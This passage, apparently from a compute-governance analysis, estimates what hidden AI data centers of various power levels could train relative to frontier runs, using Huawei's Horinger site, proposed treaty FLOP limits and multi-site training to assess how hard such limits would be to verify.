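The 2028 columns use 0.45 kW per H100e, the figure implied by Epoch AI's projection of 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site. This is optimistic for a hidden site. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the power needed per H100e would fall from today's 0.85 kW to only 0.59 kW by early 2028, and the 100 MW site would perform 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that relied on smugglers would probably also get the newest chips later than Meta.

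The next table shows how long each site would need to repeat some well-known training runs with late-2026 chips. The last row is a run that Epoch AI designed to illustrate what 10 GW could train, a power level within the forecast range for 2030.

| Run | FLOP | 10 MW site | 100 MW site | 300 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 49 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 93 days | 9 days | 3 days |
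| GPT-5 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 147 days | 15 days | 5 days |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 years | 98 days | 33 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 years | 123 days | 41 days |
| Illustrative 10 GW run | 5 × 10²⁸ | 337 years | 34 years | 11 years |

A 10 MW site could repeat Meta's largest training run of 2024 in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that the original run drew 22 MW. The hidden site would draw less, 13 MW including cooling, partly because its chips are newer.

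The alleged 200 MW site has 154 MW of IT power, enough for 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a quarter more than was used to train Grok 4. In the same time, a site at the 100 MW bound for going unnoticed in a large state could reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A misidentified site that a rival watches only by satellite could reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at its 500 MW bound, three times Grok 4's training compute.

The 500 MW bound may be too high, however, because it relies on Dylan Patel's recollection of a 5 GW aluminum plant. Epoch AI lists the 1.6 GW Bahrain smelter among the facilities that use the most power in the world. A bound set at a tenth of the smelter's power would be 160 MW, just enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days.

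### How far a hidden site would trail the frontier

This table shows each site's facility power divided by the middle-case estimate for the largest training run. If both owners used the same chips for the same length of time, the ratio of their FLOP would equal the ratio of their power.

| Date | Largest run, middle case | 10 MW site | 100 MW site | 300 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 400 MW | 3% | 33% | 98% |
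| January 2028 | 850 MW | 1.5% | 15% | 46% |
| January 2030 | 4 GW | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |

For the 100 MW site, the low and high cases give a range of 8–87% in 2026, 6–37% in 2028 and 1–8% in 2030. The 2026 range is wide because outsiders don't know how large this year's biggest run was. In all three cases, the site's share shrinks by a factor of 7 to 11 in just over three years.

Epoch AI's illustrative 10 GW run would use 65 times as many FLOP as the 100 MW site could perform in 100 days with its 2028 chips. The gap could be even wider. If training compute kept growing 4.2 times a year from Grok 4's level, a run in January 2030 would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 400 times what the site could perform in those 100 days.

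Frontier training runs only recently reached these power levels. In the Epoch AI data, the first model trained with more than 10 MW is GPT-4 (March 2023), at 19 MW, and the first with more than 100 MW is Grok 3 (February 2025), at 110 MW. EPRI's figures are somewhat higher but give the same dates.

No documented run has clearly passed 300 MW. Grok 4 may have come close in mid-2025 if xAI used all of the enlarged Colossus. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the newer site had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, or about 310 MW for the whole facility, and twice as much by April 2026. The middle case passes 300 MW in September 2026. The first run of that size therefore probably took place between mid-2025 and now, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

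Training runs as large as a hidden site could manage will also become common if no agreement stops them. Epoch AI projects 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A site with 25 MW of IT power can already reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

### Why the same power buys more every year

A hidden site with constant power falls behind the frontier, but it can still train better models over time because chips do more work per watt and developers find training methods that need less computing.

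Epoch AI found that chip efficiency improves by 26–40% a year. At that rate, the computing possible within a fixed number of megawatts doubles every two to three years. But the owner benefits only by replacing the chips, and each replacement requires new purchases and deliveries that could expose the site.

Better training methods could let a site do more with the same hardware. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page last edited in February 2026, estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the FLOP needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The page is a secondary source and its interval is wide, but individual cases such as DeepSeek's V3 also suggest rapid progress.

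Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days with late-2026 chips and the original methods would take about 160 MW of facility power. The next table shows how that requirement would fall as chips and methods improved together. Multiplying the yearly improvement in chips by the yearly improvement in methods gives a combined rate of 2.3 times a year in the slow case (1.26 × 1.8, the low rate for each), 4 times in the middle case (1.4 × 2.8), and 8 times in the fast case (1.52 × 5.3).

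| Further progress | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 MW | 160 MW | 160 MW |
| 1 year | 70 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 years | 31 MW | 10 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 3 years | 14 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.3 MW |

The outer columns are less likely than the middle one because they assume that chips and methods both improve slowly or both improve quickly. But even in the slow column, one year of progress brings the power needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 below the 100 MW bound for an unnoticed site in a large state. Three years of progress brings it below the 20 MW bound for a site in a small state.

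An agreement could slow this decline by restricting research, because the owner of a hidden site would have fewer new methods to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of that effect to future work. The state could still continue its own research in secret.

The owner also needs computing power to run the model after training it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The same chips could therefore run many more copies of an equally capable model each year.

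### Less efficient chips at Horinger

A state that can't get the best chips does less computing with the same power. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a useful example because it is close in size to the alleged secret site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, or about 220 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3.

That is 2.1 kW per H100e, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. In 100 days, Horinger could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips like those at Colossus 2, the same power would be enough for 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

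*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has expanded since then, so Horinger now has about 5.5% of its computing capacity but 14% of its IT power.

Epoch AI estimated the power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, which could support 286 MW of IT power in four buildings. The 170 MW figure is lower because one building isn't running yet and because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use. It used estimates of Huawei's sales to identify the chips, allowing four months between sale and use, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equal to about 0.76 H100e, while Nvidia's B200 is equal to about 2.5.

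The 90% interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so even if the power estimate is exactly right, the site could need anywhere from 1.2 to 4.7 kW per H100e. The low end of that range is still more than Colossus 2 needs per H100e.

Huawei may not close the efficiency gap soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e and 351 MW of IT power in early 2028, or 2.5 kW per H100e, slightly worse than now. Hyperion would need less than a fifth as much power per H100e. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is relying on stacking circuits vertically to make up for its lower performance per chip, but the first AI chip built this way won't arrive until 2030. The efficiency trend for leading chips is therefore a poor guide to the efficiency that a state dependent on Huawei can expect.

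At 2.1 kW per H100e, repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take almost 400 MW of facility power instead of 160 MW. That is above the 300 MW bound for a misidentified site in a large state that allows inspections. The run would also take about 190,000 Ascend 910C chips, a fifth of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Using domestic chips would keep the purchases out of foreign sales records but make the site larger and easier to find.

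Horinger also provides some evidence on whether analysts can tell AI data centers from ordinary ones. One part of the campus has three-story buildings almost identical in shape to the AI data centers. Because these buildings have far fewer cooling towers, Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. However, Huawei was not trying to disguise them.

### Breaking the limits in proposed treaties

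Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the limit at 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷.

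This table shows the smallest site that could reach each limit with chips like those at Colossus 2.

| Limit | H100e for a 100-day run | Facility power, 100 days | Facility power, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 0.09 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.2 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289,000 | 320 MW | 88 MW |

A site could break the strictest limit with about a three-hundredth of the 100 MW bound, which is far too little power for the site to be found by a search for buildings. The agreement would have to depend on accounting for chips, which would also be hard because the 290 H100e needed are less than 0.1% of the median estimate for chips smuggled into China. The same proposal prohibits further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP, which 29 H100e could perform in 100 days.

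A site could break the loosest limit in a year with 88 MW, which is below the bound for an unnoticed site in a large state. Doing it in 100 days would take 320 MW, so this limit looks much easier to enforce than the tighter ones only if runs are that short. The alleged 200 MW site would need about 160 days. With chips as inefficient as Horinger's, a one-year run would need about 220 MW.

Competition discourages companies from very long training runs, but an agreement that held everyone else back would remove much of that pressure. But a longer run gives searchers more time to find the site.

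Koopmanschap and Barten note that a limit has to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. If the computing needed for a given result halves every 8 months, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁶ after 27 months. The interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives a range of 17 to 47 months. A 100-day run at the new limit would need only 32 MW with today's chips. Inspectors could easily miss a site of that size, though they could probably have found one large enough for the same length of run at the old limit.

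### Splitting a run among several sites

One objection to any bound on a single site's power is that a large training run no longer needs to be in one place. Epoch AI tested this idea by designing a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity at an existing gas plant, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them.

Every site would keep a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. The sites would then combine their results and update their copies before starting the next batch. In Epoch AI's example, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process and exchanging results takes about 0.22 seconds, so training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site.

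The design needs dedicated links with 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Nobody has built a network on that scale, but Nvidia has tested the approach by training a model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because a network has more points of failure and is harder to manage.

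Epoch AI's 23 sites would be hard to hide, since even the smallest is well above the bound for an unnoticed site. A state that wanted to stay below the bound would need more, smaller sites. For example, it could replace the alleged 200 MW site with 20 sites of 10 MW each. In the worked example without inspections, a 10 MW site has an 85% chance of staying hidden for two years. If the sites were independent, the chance that all 20 would stay hidden would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, compared with around 30% for a single 200 MW site.

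Splitting therefore makes it more likely that searchers will find something, but each discovery exposes less. On average, 17 of the 20 sites, with 85% of the computing, would stay hidden for the two years. Fewer would if finding one site led inspectors to the rest, which is likely when sites share suppliers, staff and a network. The discovery of even one site would prove a violation.

The total heat and electricity use would stay about the same, but each site would be less conspicuous. Other traces would increase, because 20 sites need 20 grid connections, 20 sets of guards and technicians, and fiber links between them. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication could make distributed runs easier, which would make the network a weaker clue.

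The single-site bound would still apply to each of the 20 sites, but only the chip limit of roughly 1 GW would cap their combined power.
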